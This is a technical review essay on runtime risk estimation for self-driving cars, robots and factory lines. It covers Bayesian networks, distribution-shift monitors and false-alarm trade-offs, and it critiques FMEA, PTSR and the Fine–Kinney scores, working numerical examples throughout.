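*SINADRA* (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment; Reich and Trapp, 2020) proposed using clues that braking is likely before it happens. The clues can include road layout, light, weather, traffic rules and how other road users are interacting. Engineers connect them in a Bayesian network, a graph of variables with conditional probabilities, and the software updates the probabilities when it observes some of the variables.

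Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, turned the proposal into open-source software that works in four steps. The software first identifies the class of situation, such as following another vehicle. It then uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability of each of the other driver's possible intentions. It uses these probabilities to generate a range of possible paths for the other vehicle, then rates the risk those paths create.

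A single update shows how much one clue can matter. Suppose a car is following a van, and vans on this kind of road brake hard within any three seconds 2% of the time. The camera then detects a pedestrian stepping towards a crossing ahead of the van. Records show such a pedestrian in 60% of the cases where a vehicle braked hard and in 5% of the cases where it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the van will brake hard is now

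P(brake | pedestrian) = (0.60 × 0.02) / (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.012 / 0.061 ≈ 20%.

If hard braking would cause a collision one time in ten at the present distance, the risk has risen from 0.2% to 2%. With a limit of 0.5%, the car has to react, although the van hasn't changed its speed. The car could drop back until hard braking would cause a collision only one time in fifty, which brings the risk down to 0.4%.

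The result depends heavily on numbers that engineers supply. If pedestrians approach the crossing in 20% of the cases where there is no braking, instead of 5%, the probability of braking after the observation is only 6%, and the risk of a collision is 0.6% instead of 2%. A network built for quiet suburbs could therefore give poor estimates in a busy city centre.

Reich and colleagues demonstrated their software, SINADRA, by estimating the risk that a vehicle ahead brakes in CARLA, a driving simulator. This showed that the calculation works, but not how often its predictions would be right on real roads. *Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) feeds SINADRA's predictions into a controller that plans the car's movements to keep the probability of violating a constraint below a chosen limit. That limit may not hold if the predictions are wrong,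 so it is important that a separate emergency braking assistant takes over if the car violates a constraint anyway.

Bayesian networks can also describe the car's own condition. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses one to calculate a running confidence value from the weather, road type and the car's speed, again in CARLA. Weather affects how well a camera works, but a confidence value based on weather can't show whether the image-recognition network has just misread a particular image.

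### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The SafeML method detects distribution shift while a trained model is in use. It compares the data the model is receiving with its training data and flags the model's output as unreliable if the two differ too much.

Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, used SafeML on a network that classifies traffic signs. When the network classifies an image as, say, a 60 km/h sign, SafeML compares the image's pixel values with those of the training images for that sign. It uses the predicted class because the correct class is unknown on the road. The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If two images are identical except that every pixel in one is ten units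 brighter, the distance between their pixel distributions is ten.

The software then needs to know whether a distance is unusually large. It draws B random resamples and calculates

p = (number of resamples whose distance from the training data is at least as large as the image's) / B.

It does this for red, green and blue, and flags the image if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or lower. A well-calibrated test would still flag up to 3% of ordinary images, because each colour has a 1% chance of producing a p-value that low. The real figure may be higher, because a single photograph usually has a narrower range of pixel values than a whole class of photographs. The test could therefore flag many images that the network classifies correctly.

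The network that reads the traffic signs is part of a simulated vehicle platoon, in which autonomous vehicles follow a human-driven one at a set distance. Each follower has a Bayesian network that combines the sign as read, the SafeML flag, the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the distance measurements. It outputs a probability for each of six states, ranging from "fully safe" through "warning" and "high risk" to "critical ML failure", in which the vehicle falls back to a simpler form of adaptive cruise control.

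Arshadizadeh and colleagues kept the distances constant and varied the sign, the flag and the speed. Their results come down to four combinations.

| SafeML flag | Vehicle's speed | Most likely state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Within the limit as read | Fully safe | 42% |
| No | Above the limit as read | Elevated risk | 32% |
| Yes | Within the limit as read | Critical ML failure | 54% |
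| Yes | Above the limit as read | Critical ML failure | 42% |

Without SafeML, the probability of "critical ML failure" stayed at 4% in every case. A vehicle could misread a sign, exceed the real speed limit and still be rated as most likely "fully safe". SafeML's flag alone was enough to make the vehicle fall back, even when its speed and distance looked normal.

Two of the eight flags were false alarms, raised for signs the network had read correctly. It had misread the other six, including an 80 km/h sign that it took for 120. Arshadizadeh and colleagues regard the fallback after a false alarm as harmless. That seems plausible for one sign, but a platoon that keeps falling back loses the short gaps between vehicles that save fuel and road space. The study doesn't show how often this would happen, because it concentrates on misread signs and reports only a handful of cases. It also gives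 no rate of missed errors. The text describes two unflagged signs as misreadings that SafeML failed to catch, but the table lists both as correctly read.

### Learning the risk from simulated runs

With SINADRA, engineers have to decide which clues matter and how they are connected. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) also start from a list of possible states, but they learn the probabilities from simulated runs of the system.

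One of their examples is an autonomous aircraft that approaches a runway while vehicles are moving on the ground. They describe it with a hidden Markov model, which consists of states (here, the positions of the aircraft and vehicles), the probability of moving from each state to the next, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The states are hidden because the monitor receives only noisy readings. The monitor uses the readings so far to calculate how probable each state is, and then the chance that the aircraft will break a safety rule, such as a minimum distance, within a set number of steps.

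Learned probabilities are unreliable when the data contain few examples. Skurka and colleagues therefore learn an interval for each probability. Suppose the initial interval for "a waiting truck drives onto the runway in the next step" runs from 0.10 to 0.90 and has the weight of 10 observations. The simulator then produces 90 more cases, and the truck drives onto the runway in 18 of them. The new bounds are

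- lower: (10 × 0.10 + 18) / (10 + 90) = 0.19
- upper: (10 × 0.90 + 18) / (10 + 90) = 0.27.

When new data contradict the old interval, the method gives it less weight and so adjusts faster. The intervals stay wide for situations that rarely occur.

The monitor reports the highest risk that any combination of probabilities within the intervals would produce. If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, it never reports less risk than an ideal monitor would calculate from the same readings. Wide intervals make it overestimate the risk, so the researchers look for readings where the highest and lowest possible risks are far apart and run more simulations of similar situations.

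The researchers compared the interval model with an ordinary hidden Markov model, which has one number for each probability. In a test where one robot observes another and has to avoid a collision, the ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences of readings, while the interval model almost always overestimated it. Most of the ordinary model's errors were small, but in a test built around very rare situations, it sometimes rated a high risk as low. Two methods that predicted risk directly from the readings, without a model of the system, were less accurate than the interval model.

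These results come from small simulated problems, and the methods performed poorly on the largest ones. In an airport model with 10,760 states, every method produced estimates far from the ideal, and a version with 21,520 states didn't finish within twelve hours. The intervals are also mathematically guaranteed to converge on the true probabilities only if the list of states is complete. In a snakes-and-ladders test with some variables withheld, the interval model underestimated the risk for some sequences.

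Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose applying hidden states to slower changes. Their software would predict how an AI system will interact with its environment, measure the prediction error, and use it to update separate risk levels for the system's datasets, hardware and models. Operators would then know which part to restrict. The only support so far is a set of proofs under stated assumptions and an illustrative example. They also concede that behaviour alone may not reveal which part is responsible. For example, blurred images could come from a failing camera or from fog that was absent from the training data.

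### Does worst-case design make machines needlessly slow?

The main argument for estimating risk while a system runs is that worst-case assumptions limit its performance, as Reich and Trapp write of autonomous vehicles. Schneider and colleagues give the example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that covers things like the distance between cars. Engineers fix its parameters during development, but human drivers break its rules quite often in ordinary traffic, so a car that obeys them may drive too cautiously. With a running estimate of risk, the car could adjust the parameters to the situation.

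Mobile robots in warehouses have the same problem. *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (Reich, Gerber and colleagues, 2022) describes two existing ways to protect workers. Companies either keep people and robots in separate areas, or draw a worst-case zone around each worker and stop the robot if its path overlaps with the zone. In a project with the manufacturer Hitachi, Fraunhofer IESE, the research institute behind SINADRA, replaced these fixed assumptions with continuously updated estimates. The institute predicts that with its approach, robots would spend 20% less time moving when people and robots move in similar directions. This is a favourable situation, because a worker walking ahead of a robot in the same direction is less likely to cross its path than one coming from the side.

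Whether this gain is worthwhile depends on how often the estimator misses a danger. Suppose a robot meets workers 10,000 times a year, and in 500 of these encounters the worker steps into its path. At full speed, one in ten of these steps ends in a collision, and at low speed one in a thousand. A robot that always slows down near people causes an average of 0.5 collisions a year. If it slows down only when the estimator predicts a step, and the estimator misses 1% of them, five workers a year step into its path while it is at full speed, and the average doubles to about 1.0. If the estimator misses 10%, the average is about 5.5, eleven times the original. The estimator could miss at most one step in a thousand to keep the average within 10% of that of a robot that always slows down.

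Predictions also don't always save time. *RCSP* (2026) tests a method that lets robots plan for several possible movements of the obstacles around them. In one simulation, robots using it succeeded more often and collided less, but they took longer and moved more jerkily. A simple distance rule did just as well when a robot could observe everything relevant and danger depended only on its current distance from obstacles. Prediction helped when the robot had to commit to a move before the danger was visible in its immediate surroundings.

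Some of the gain doesn't require prediction. Schneider and colleagues use conditional safety certificates, in which experts decide beforehand what a machine can guarantee under which conditions, and the machine only checks whether those conditions hold. In their example, a baler controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The baler's manufacturer doesn't know which tractor a farmer will use, so it would otherwise have to assume the worst about unwanted acceleration. With certificates on both machines, the baler can set a maximum speed based on what that particular tractor guarantees. The check uses simple logic that engineers can test with ordinary safety methods. The worst-case argument is therefore strongest when the missing information is a fact a machine can check, such as the condition of its brakes, and weaker when it is a guess about what a person will do next.

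### False alarms and missed failures

Every estimator with a limit makes two kinds of error, false alarms and missed hazards, and moving the limit reduces one but increases the other. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk of a language-model monitor as the probability that it raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. This is a demanding measure because a monitor that checks repeatedly has many chances to be wrong. A camera monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would flag 1,800 images in an hour of uneventful driving.

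The 5% rate is realistic for a test of this kind. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, set their monitor to that rate in a test on 2,693 photographs containing 10,777 people. The monitor compares the internal signals of an object detector with those of a larger, general-purpose vision model, and rejects an image when the two don't match. The detector found 64.3% of the people without the monitor, and 84.5% of those in the images the monitor accepted. It still missed about one person in six in the accepted images, and a car would need some other way to deal with the rejected ones.

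Zimmermann and colleagues also tested monitors that detect unfamiliar images, as SafeML does, at the same false-alarm rate. With three common methods, the detector found only about 65% of the people in accepted images, hardly more than with no monitor. The detector can miss a small or half-hidden person in a familiar image, and an unusual image may cause no trouble. Detecting distribution shift is therefore useful for noticing that conditions have changed, but it is a poor substitute for predicting errors.

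Their own monitor also did much worse on unfamiliar images. In principle it should reject these, because the two models' signals should stop matching when either model receives something new. But when the researchers applied it to six other types of image without changing the limit, the detector found on average only 34.2% of the people in accepted images. Cartoons and tattoos, which have little relevance to driving, lower this average. In photographs of rain, snow and fog, the detector found 71.4% of the people in accepted images, compared with roughly 65% to 68% for the other methods.

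Developers can set a monitor to raise fewer false alarms, but it will then catch fewer failures. *RAPT* (2026) presents a monitor for humanoid robots that checks for unfamiliar conditions fifty times a second and limits false alarms to 0.5% of simulated episodes. Under this limit, several existing methods that otherwise separated normal from abnormal conditions reasonably well lost much of their sensitivity. RAPT's detection rate for abnormal episodes was 34 percentage points higher than that of the best of these methods.

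Another remedy is to combine several measurements before acting. Schneider and colleagues report that a common way of estimating a network's uncertainty gives high values so often that a machine would react far too frequently. Averaging over successive images prevents some of these reactions, because a brief high value in one image has little effect on the average, but it also delays the response to a real failure.

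### Shared sensors and missing hazards

A monitor can fail at the same time as the network it checks if both use the same camera. In the van example, suppose low sun hides the pedestrian from the camera. The Bayesian network then receives the observation "no pedestrian", and the probability that the van will brake hard falls from 2% to 0.9%, since (0.40 × 0.02) / (0.40 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.009. The car therefore gets a lower estimate of the risk when it should get a higher one. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor uses a second model, which helps against detector errors, but both models receive the same image. A radar or a second camera at a different angle would give more independent evidence.

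Yang and Wang's experiment shows what a simple monitor can catch and how its rules limit it. The monitor checks a pedestrian detector's output against a rule that engineers write beforehand: any pedestrian within 30 metres must be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the images. They ran 200 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, half of them ordinary and half with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the safety requirement in 31 of the difficult runs without giving any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and a pedestrian disappeared from twelve successive images. The monitor raised an alarm because it had been tracking the pedestrian, who could not have vanished.

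The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% of runs. The 93.5% detection rate they report is also imprecise, because the same kind of calculation for the 29 detected failures gives a range of 79% to 99%.

In both missed cases, the detector had classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule covered only objects that the detector had recognised as pedestrians. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. This is easy to check in a simulator because the software has a list of everything in the scene. A car on the road has no such list, so checking the new rule would require evidence from another source, such as a radar that detects the supposed statue moving.

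SINADRA's network and Skurka and colleagues' list of states can have the same kind of gaps. Yang and Wang try to find gaps early by blocking or distorting sensors in simulation and by searching for situations that break their rules. After an alarm during operation, engineers can examine the recorded data and improve the rule or the network. But a hazard that triggers no alarm leaves no such recording, so people have to discover it another way, such as through an accident or a near miss.

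### Running out of time

A correct risk estimate can still arrive too late. Skurka and colleagues' interval model, which they hadn't tried to make fast, took 20 milliseconds to produce one estimate in a problem with 2,161 states, about eleven times as long as the ordinary model. That could be a large part of a control cycle lasting tens of milliseconds. By contrast, Yang and Wang's rule used less than 0.1% of the computing time of the detector it monitored.

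Some recent monitors are far more demanding. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines ways to check whether a driving model's written reasoning matches its planned path. The model produces ten plans a second, so a monitor has 100 milliseconds to check each plan before the next one appears. Some of the monitors are language models on remote servers, where the delay includes the network connection and the provider's queue. A slower monitor could still be useful for reviewing a journey afterwards, or for less urgent decisions such as whether to leave the motorway at the next exit.

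Responding to a risk also takes time. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* describes methods that treat the delay between starting a change and seeing its effect as one of the drawbacks of the change. In a car, this delay can limit which responses are available. Schneider and colleagues question whether drivers who have been allowed to take their eyes off the road can take over in time, given how far ahead today's sensors can detect trouble. At 100 km/h, a car whose sensors reach 150 metres ahead covers that distance in 5.4 seconds. If the driver needs ten seconds to put down a phone and understand the traffic, a request to take over comes too late, so the car must be able to brake or pull over by itself.

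Braking can also create danger. Yang and Wang point out that a false alarm could make a car brake suddenly on a clear motorway. A gentler response, such as easing off the accelerator, does less harm if the alarm is false but leaves less distance to stop if it is real. Designers can reduce this conflict by having the car respond mildly at first and brake hard only once a second, independent sensor confirms the danger, provided the car is still far enough from the hazard to wait.

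## What did one study show by applying FMEA and a time-based score to the same factory line?

Berezutskyi proposes a risk score for factories, called PTSR, that a safety team calculates by multiplying three numbers. This is far simpler than continuously estimating risk for cars and robots, which takes simulators, sensor models and a lot of software. He applies PTSR alongside FMEA to one accident and does all the calculations by hand.

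### The accident on the packaging line

The accident happened at a food plant where an AI system controlled an automated packaging line. The system identified products by camera, checked the packaging and coordinated the line's robotic arms. During scheduled maintenance, a worker entered an arm's working zone without stopping the line. The system didn't detect the worker, who suffered a hand injury.

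Berezutskyi applied FMEA to the accident with the usual ratings for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). He treated an RPN above about 100 as high priority.

| Failure | Cause | Consequence | S | O | D | RPN | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system doesn't detect a worker | Too little training data, unusual poses | Injury | 9 | 6 | 5 | 270 | More varied data, laser and thermal sensors |
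| The AI has no link to the emergency systems | Inadequate design | Nothing stops the equipment | 8 | 4 | 6 | 192 | Physical emergency stops, a link between the AI and the safety circuits |
| AI modules lose contact with each other | Network or communication error | Unpredictable behaviour | 7 | 5 | 4 | 140 | Safe shutdown when contact is lost |

The first row is the most convincing. Computer vision has trouble with people in awkward poses, in protective clothing or partly out of view, and a maintenance worker leaning into a machine may be all three at once. Thermal and depth sensors would help because they don't depend on the person resembling those in the training images.

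The second row is harder to follow because a missing link to the emergency stop is a permanent feature of the design, so it's unclear what an occurrence rating of 4 refers to. Adding the link wouldn't have prevented this accident by itself, because an AI system that hasn't detected anyone wouldn't trigger a stop. A gate that cuts the arm's power when opened would have worked without image recognition, but the table doesn't mention one. It also has no row for the first problem, which was that someone could walk into the zone while the line was running. An analyst using STPA would probably have started there, since the method covers people's actions as well as the machine's.

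The ratings are expert judgements for a preliminary ranking. Berezutskyi adapted them to the case from typical values in international practice. It is unclear how much he adapted them, because "incorrect recognition" has the same ratings of 9, 6 and 5 in a general table of AI failures earlier in his paper. The detection rating of 5 also seems too low for a line where nothing detected the worker. On his scale, 10 means a failure is never detected, and a detection rating of 9 would raise the RPN to 486.

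His threshold of 100 doesn't help a plant choose between these problems. The lowest RPN among the eight failures in the two tables is 140, so all eight are high priorities. A plant that can afford only one remedy has to choose by the order of the RPNs, which can mislead because the ratings are only ranks.

Berezutskyi recommends FMEA for the design phase, but he did this analysis after the injury, when he already knew that the system could miss a worker. The case shows that an analyst can fit such an accident into an FMEA table, but it can't show whether a team would have listed the failure before the line opened, or rated it highly enough to buy the extra sensors.

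### Adding exposure time

PTSR, short for "probability – time – severity risk", is the product of three factors:

R = P × T × S

P is the probability that the hazard occurs, T is how long a worker is exposed to it, and S is the severity of the consequences. R determines whether the situation is rated acceptable, moderately hazardous or unacceptable. Berezutskyi adapted PTSR from a method published in 2017 that used the number of workers instead of time.

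An example with invented ratings shows how time in the arm's zone changes R. P is 6 and S is 9, the same as the occurrence and severity ratings for the undetected worker. Someone who frees a jammed carton is in the zone only briefly, so T is 2 and R = 6 × 2 × 9 = 108. Replacing a worn gripper takes much longer, so T is 8 and R = 6 × 8 × 9 = 432. Both jobs have an RPN of 270 because the RPN doesn't include time in the zone.

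A separate time factor distinguishes how often the camera misses people from how long they stand in front of it. An FMEA team could get a similar effect by raising the occurrence rating for the longer job, but the rating would then combine both. The team would have to revise it whenever the maintenance schedule changed, and nobody could tell from the number whether to retrain the network or shorten the job.

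Because FMEA takes little account of time, Berezutskyi reserves it for the design phase and recommends PTSR for operation and real-time monitoring, when the AI system's behaviour may change.

The AI system can't be the only source for T, the exposure time. On the packaging line, it didn't detect that anyone was there, so it would have recorded an exposure time of zero. A maintenance log would be good enough for a monthly review. A real-time score would need something like a sensor on the gate, but the plant could connect that sensor to the arm's power supply and stop the arm without calculating a score. PTSR therefore looks more useful for periodic reviews of a line than for software that has to prevent injuries.

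### When time counts twice

Whether it makes sense to multiply by time depends on what P means. Suppose a worker in the zone has a 0.1% chance of being hit by the arm each minute. The chance is then about 0.2% for a two-minute job and 0.8% for an eight-minute job. Here P is a rate per minute and T is in minutes, so their product is the chance of an injury during the job.

The multiplication is an approximation that works while the result is small. For a rate p per minute and t minutes, the exact chance of at least one injury is

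1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

if the minutes are independent. For eight minutes this is still 0.8%. For 2,000 minutes, roughly a working week, it is 86%, while simple multiplication gives an impossible 200%. The product is still meaningful in that case if one reads it as the expected number of hits, which is two.

Suppose the plant takes P from its accident records, where 0.2% of the short jobs and 0.8% of the long ones led to an injury. These figures already reflect the time each job takes. Multiplying them by two and eight minutes gives 0.4 and 6.4, so the long job appears sixteen times as risky as the short one when it is four times as risky. A manager relying on these scores would put too much effort into long jobs and neglect short ones that workers do many times a day.

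Berezutskyi defines P only as the "probability of hazard occurrence", without giving a time period, so either reading is possible. The mistake is also hard to notice with ratings from 1 to 10, because a 6 has no unit to show whether it covers a minute or a whole job.

He also defines T in two ways, as the system's reaction time in his methods and as the length of the worker's exposure in his results. These can differ greatly, since a worker might spend ten minutes near an arm that stops half a second after the system detects someone. Engineers can shorten the reaction time with faster software or better brakes, and a supervisor can shorten the exposure by rescheduling the work. In the accident, the system never reacted, so T has no value under the first definition.

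### Exposure in older safety scores

Safety engineers were including exposure in their scores half a century earlier. Fine (1971), in *Mathematical Evaluations for Controlling Hazards*, wanted to help the safety staff of a US Navy laboratory decide which hazards to deal with first. His risk score is

R = C × E × P

where C stands for the consequences, E for exposure and P for probability. He avoids double counting by dividing an accident into two stages. Exposure is how often a "hazard-event" occurs, meaning the first undesirable event that could lead to the accident. Probability is the chance that the rest of the accident follows once that event has happened.

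One of his examples is a machine shop where workers clean with compressed air, which can blow metal chips into people's eyes. The hazard-event is somebody taking off their safety glasses while still in the area. This happens many times a day, so E is 10. Once the glasses are off, it's "quite possible" that a chip hits an eye (P = 6) and causes a disabling injury (C = 5), so the score is 300. If people took off their glasses only about once a week, E would be 3 and the score would fall to 90. P would stay the same because a chip is just as dangerous to an unprotected eye.

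On the packaging line, the hazard-event would be a worker entering the zone while the line is running. The plant could count these entries from its records. It would separately estimate how likely an entry is to end in injury, and could lower that likelihood with better sensors.

Kinney and Wiruth (1976), in *Practical Risk Analysis for Safety Management*, based their version on Fine's. They multiply likelihood, exposure and consequence, and use the score to decide what to do. A score below 20 may be acceptable, 70 to 200 requires correction, 200 to 400 requires immediate correction, and above 400 a company should consider stopping the operation. For the packaging line, one might rate a serious injury at 7 and its likelihood at 6. If workers enter the zone weekly, the exposure rating is 3 and the score is 126, so correction is needed. Daily entries raise the rating to 6 and the score to 252,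 which requires immediate correction. The method is still in use, and Prevent's *Wat is de Kinney-methode?*, a Dutch-language workplace guide, explains it with a similar six-step exposure scale.

However, Kinney and Wiruth describe likelihood simply as the likelihood that the hazardous event will occur. They dropped Fine's condition that the first event has already happened. Birgören (2017), in *Fine Kinney Risk Analizi Yönteminde Risk Faktörlerinin Hesaplama Zorlukları ve Çözüm Önerileri*, a Turkish paper on the difficulties of calculating these scores, shows why this matters. In his example, a worker grinds metal without goggles or a machine guard one day in seven, and one in ten of these days ends in an eye injury. The chance of an injury on any given day is

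1/7 × 1/10 = 1/70.

An analyst who overlooks the condition uses the overall chance of an injury, 1/70, as the probability and multiplies it by the exposure again:

1/7 × 1/70 = 1/490.

The risk now looks seven times smaller than it is. Double counting makes an occasional hazard look almost harmless here, though it made long jobs look worse than they were in the packaging example. Birgören finds that people often make this mistake in workplaces and don't notice it because the rating scales don't show the actual probabilities. He recommends returning to Fine's definition.

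PTSR could fill a gap in the older scores. Fine rates how often exposure happens but ignores how long it lasts, so a worker who reaches into the zone for five seconds every day gets the same exposure rating as one who spends half an hour there every day. PTSR would distinguish them. But if T covers only a single visit, PTSR gives the same score to a daily job and a yearly one. A plant could solve both problems by adding up the minutes that all workers spend in the zone each month, which would also account for the number of people, as the 2017 method did.

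This works only with real units. If six workers each spend ten minutes in the zone and P is a rate per minute, the expected number of injuries is six times that for one worker. Ratings don't scale this way, and Birgören warns against calculating a score for one worker and multiplying it by six. On Kinney and Wiruth's exposure scale, for example, going from yearly to daily exposure raises the rating twelvefold, from 0.5 to 6, although someone who works 250 days a year is exposed about 250 times as often.

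Fine also accounts for the cost of the remedy. He divides the risk score by one rating for cost and another for how much of the hazard would remain, and considers the expense justified if the result is above 10. Safer nozzles for all 50 air hoses, at $400 in total, score 50. A $1,500 pavement beside a road that cars and pedestrians share scores only 6.25, so he suggests cheaper measures such as lowering speeds and enforcing one-way traffic. He concedes that the limit of 10 is arbitrary. Still, a plant choosing between laser sensors and a gate switch needs some comparison of this kind, and neither the RPN nor PTSR provides one.

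### The missing PTSR scores

Berezutskyi concludes that adding PTSR to FMEA "significantly improved the accuracy and relevance" of risk assessment in real-time systems, but his paper contains no PTSR scores to support this. He writes that the undetected worker received a higher PTSR rating because of a prolonged presence in the danger zone, but he doesn't give values for P, T or S or say how long the worker was there. It's also unclear what the rating was higher than. An RPN and a PTSR score are products of different factors, so their sizes can't be meaningfully compared. Fine similarly called a single risk score from his own method meaningless until one has calculated others to compare it with.

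Berezutskyi hasn't yet shown the improvement in accuracy that he proposes. Even a full set of scores would show only that the two methods rank hazards differently. To demonstrate better accuracy, he would have to compare both rankings with something independent, such as later injuries on similar lines. He acknowledges that experimental validation was limited. His analysis also assumes an AI system that doesn't learn while it runs, although he recommends PTSR particularly for systems that adapt.

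There are other reasons to be cautious about the paper. It spells out PTSR as "potential task safety risk" in the introduction and as "probability – time – severity risk" later. Berezutskyi suggests FMEA, HAZOP and either ISO 21448 or STRIDE, a method for identifying security threats, as the best two or three methods for a company introducing AI, and leaves out PTSR. More seriously, he matches the three RPNs to different failures in his conclusions than in his table.

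| RPN | Failure in the FMEA table | Failure in the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| 270 | The system doesn't detect a worker | Uncontrolled intervention by the algorithm in critical operations |
| 192 | The AI has no link to the emergency systems | Products classified wrongly |
| 140 | AI modules lose contact with each other | Accuracy declines as the environment changes |

A manager who read only the conclusions might pay for a better product classifier when the table calls for work on the emergency stop.

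Exposure time is worth recording regardless of these results, because the RPN has no factor for it and a worker who spends an hour a day beside a robotic arm has more chances to be hurt than one who spends a minute there. But a plant can't work out what to repair from exposure time alone, and Berezutskyi lists PTSR's failure to cover causal relationships as a limitation. If the score for a line rises from 108 to 432 because maintenance jobs have become longer, the plant can shorten the jobs or stop the line while people work on it. The team has to go back to the FMEA to find out why the camera misses a crouching worker and what else could stop the arm when that happens.

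## How does a design-stage analysis become a running risk estimate?

Engineers convert FMEA entries in advance into quantities that software can measure and calculate with, because software that has to judge a situation within a second can't interpret a table of words. A safety team reviewing a packaging line, by contrast, has time to reread the FMEA and discuss what each entry means that month.

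| Design-stage entry | Counterpart in operation | Example for the emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | A state of the system to watch for | The radar has stopped sending data |
| Cause | A variable to observe | The temperature of the processor |
| Control | A barrier with a probability of success | The radar triggers the brakes when the network misses a pedestrian |
| Effect | A consequence with a highest acceptable rate | Collisions with pedestrians per million kilometres |

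Some entries in the design-stage analysis have no direct counterpart in the running estimate. No sensor in the car can observe the shortage of night images behind the brake's late reports, so engineers have to measure the light instead, because darkness brings the failure out. The tests on recorded night drives ended before the car went on sale, so they can't stop a collision, but their results can help engineers estimate how often the network will succeed in the dark.

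Engineers also have to replace the occurrence ratings with frequencies, such as two late reports per hundred pedestrians at night.

### From a bow-tie diagram to a collision rate

Engineers at Vanderbilt University worked through all of these conversions in *ReSonAte*, mainly for a self-driving car in the CARLA simulator. A neural network drives the car using images from three cameras, and a radar-based emergency brake can override the network.

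The engineers first analysed how the components could fail and designed monitors for the failures, such as software that detects a blurred or covered camera. They then did a hazard analysis and drew a bow-tie diagram for obstructions on the road. The diagram has two threats, a pedestrian crossing the road and a vehicle in the car's path. In both cases the driving network should slow the car in time. If it doesn't, the car approaches the obstruction at an unsafe speed, which is the loss of control at the centre of the diagram. The emergency brake is then the only barrier left before a collision.

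To calculate with the diagram, the engineers gave each threat a rate and each barrier a probability of success. Both can depend on the current state s, which consists of the failure modes that are present, conditions such as rain, and the outputs of the monitors. The rate of collisions along one path is

R(collision | s) = R(threat | s) × (1 − p₁(s)) × (1 − p₂(s))

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the driving network and the emergency brake work in that state.

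Suppose a car meets two obstructions a minute, the driving network copes with 90% of them, and the emergency brake works in 80% of the remaining cases. The car then has

2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04

collisions a minute, or one every 25 minutes. If the radar fails, the emergency brake can't work at all, and the rate rises to 2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, or one collision every five minutes.

Engineers can use the same model at the design stage by averaging over the states they expect. If the radar is out of action 1% of the time, the average is 0.99 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0416 collisions a minute. This average does not show that the risk is five times as high during an outage. In the running calculation, the software replaces the assumed 1% with the radar's actual condition.

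The engineers also set a maximum acceptable rate for each severity class. With a limit of 0.1 collisions a minute, the car in the example could keep driving while its radar works but would have to stop if the radar failed.

### Estimating how well each barrier works

Expert judgement is a common source for the probabilities in a bow-tie diagram. The Vanderbilt engineers used simulation instead. To study how well the driving network deals with other vehicles, they ran 300 simulations in which a vehicle blocked the car's path exactly once and pedestrians never did. They varied the weather and the condition of the cameras and counted how often the car lost control of the situation. For each condition, they estimated the barrier's probability of success with Laplace's rule of succession:

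p = 1 − (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of runs with that condition, and k is the number of those runs in which the barrier failed. If the centre camera is blurred in 40 runs and the network fails in 25 of them, p is 1 − 26/42, or 38%. Adding 1 to k and 2 to n prevents the estimate from reaching exactly 0% or 100% after a few runs.

The driving network's success depends on seven variables. Six are yes-or-no signals for blur and obstruction on the three cameras, and the seventh is the output of a monitor for unfamiliar images. The six signals alone have 64 possible combinations, so 300 runs would leave fewer than five for each. The engineers therefore estimated the effect of each variable separately and combined the results. For two variables a and b, their formula comes down to

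P(works | a, b) = P(works | a) × P(works | b) / P(works).

If the network succeeds 40% of the time overall, 35% with a blurred centre camera and 27% with a blurred right camera, it should succeed about 24% of the time when both are blurred. This saves many simulations, but it assumes that the variables are independent, both in general and among the runs in which the barrier works. When they aren't, the estimate can be badly wrong. For a barrier that works 50% of the time overall, 80% in daylight and 80% on dry roads, the formula gives an impossible success rate of 128% in daylight on dry roads.

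A single FMEA rating for the emergency brake would not show how much its performance depends on rain. The brake's estimated probability of success was 83% in little or no rain and about 70% in moderate rain, but only 4% to 6% in the heaviest rain. If the engineers used Laplace's rule here as well, the two lowest figures would be consistent with the brake failing in all 22 runs at one level of rain and all 16 at the next. The drop is partly due to the simulator, which makes the radar signal noisier as rain increases. A real radar might perform better or worse.

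### Comparing the estimates with actual collisions

The engineers then tested the complete calculation in about 600 runs, using 46 scenes with different weather. They also brightened, blurred or partly covered the camera images. For six scenes of increasing difficulty, they averaged the results of 20 runs per scene.

| Collisions per minute | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 | Scene 5 | Scene 6 |
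|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.15 | 1.96 |
| Observed | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.67 |

The estimates put the scenes in almost the right order. With only 20 runs per scene, chance alone could explain gaps of this size.

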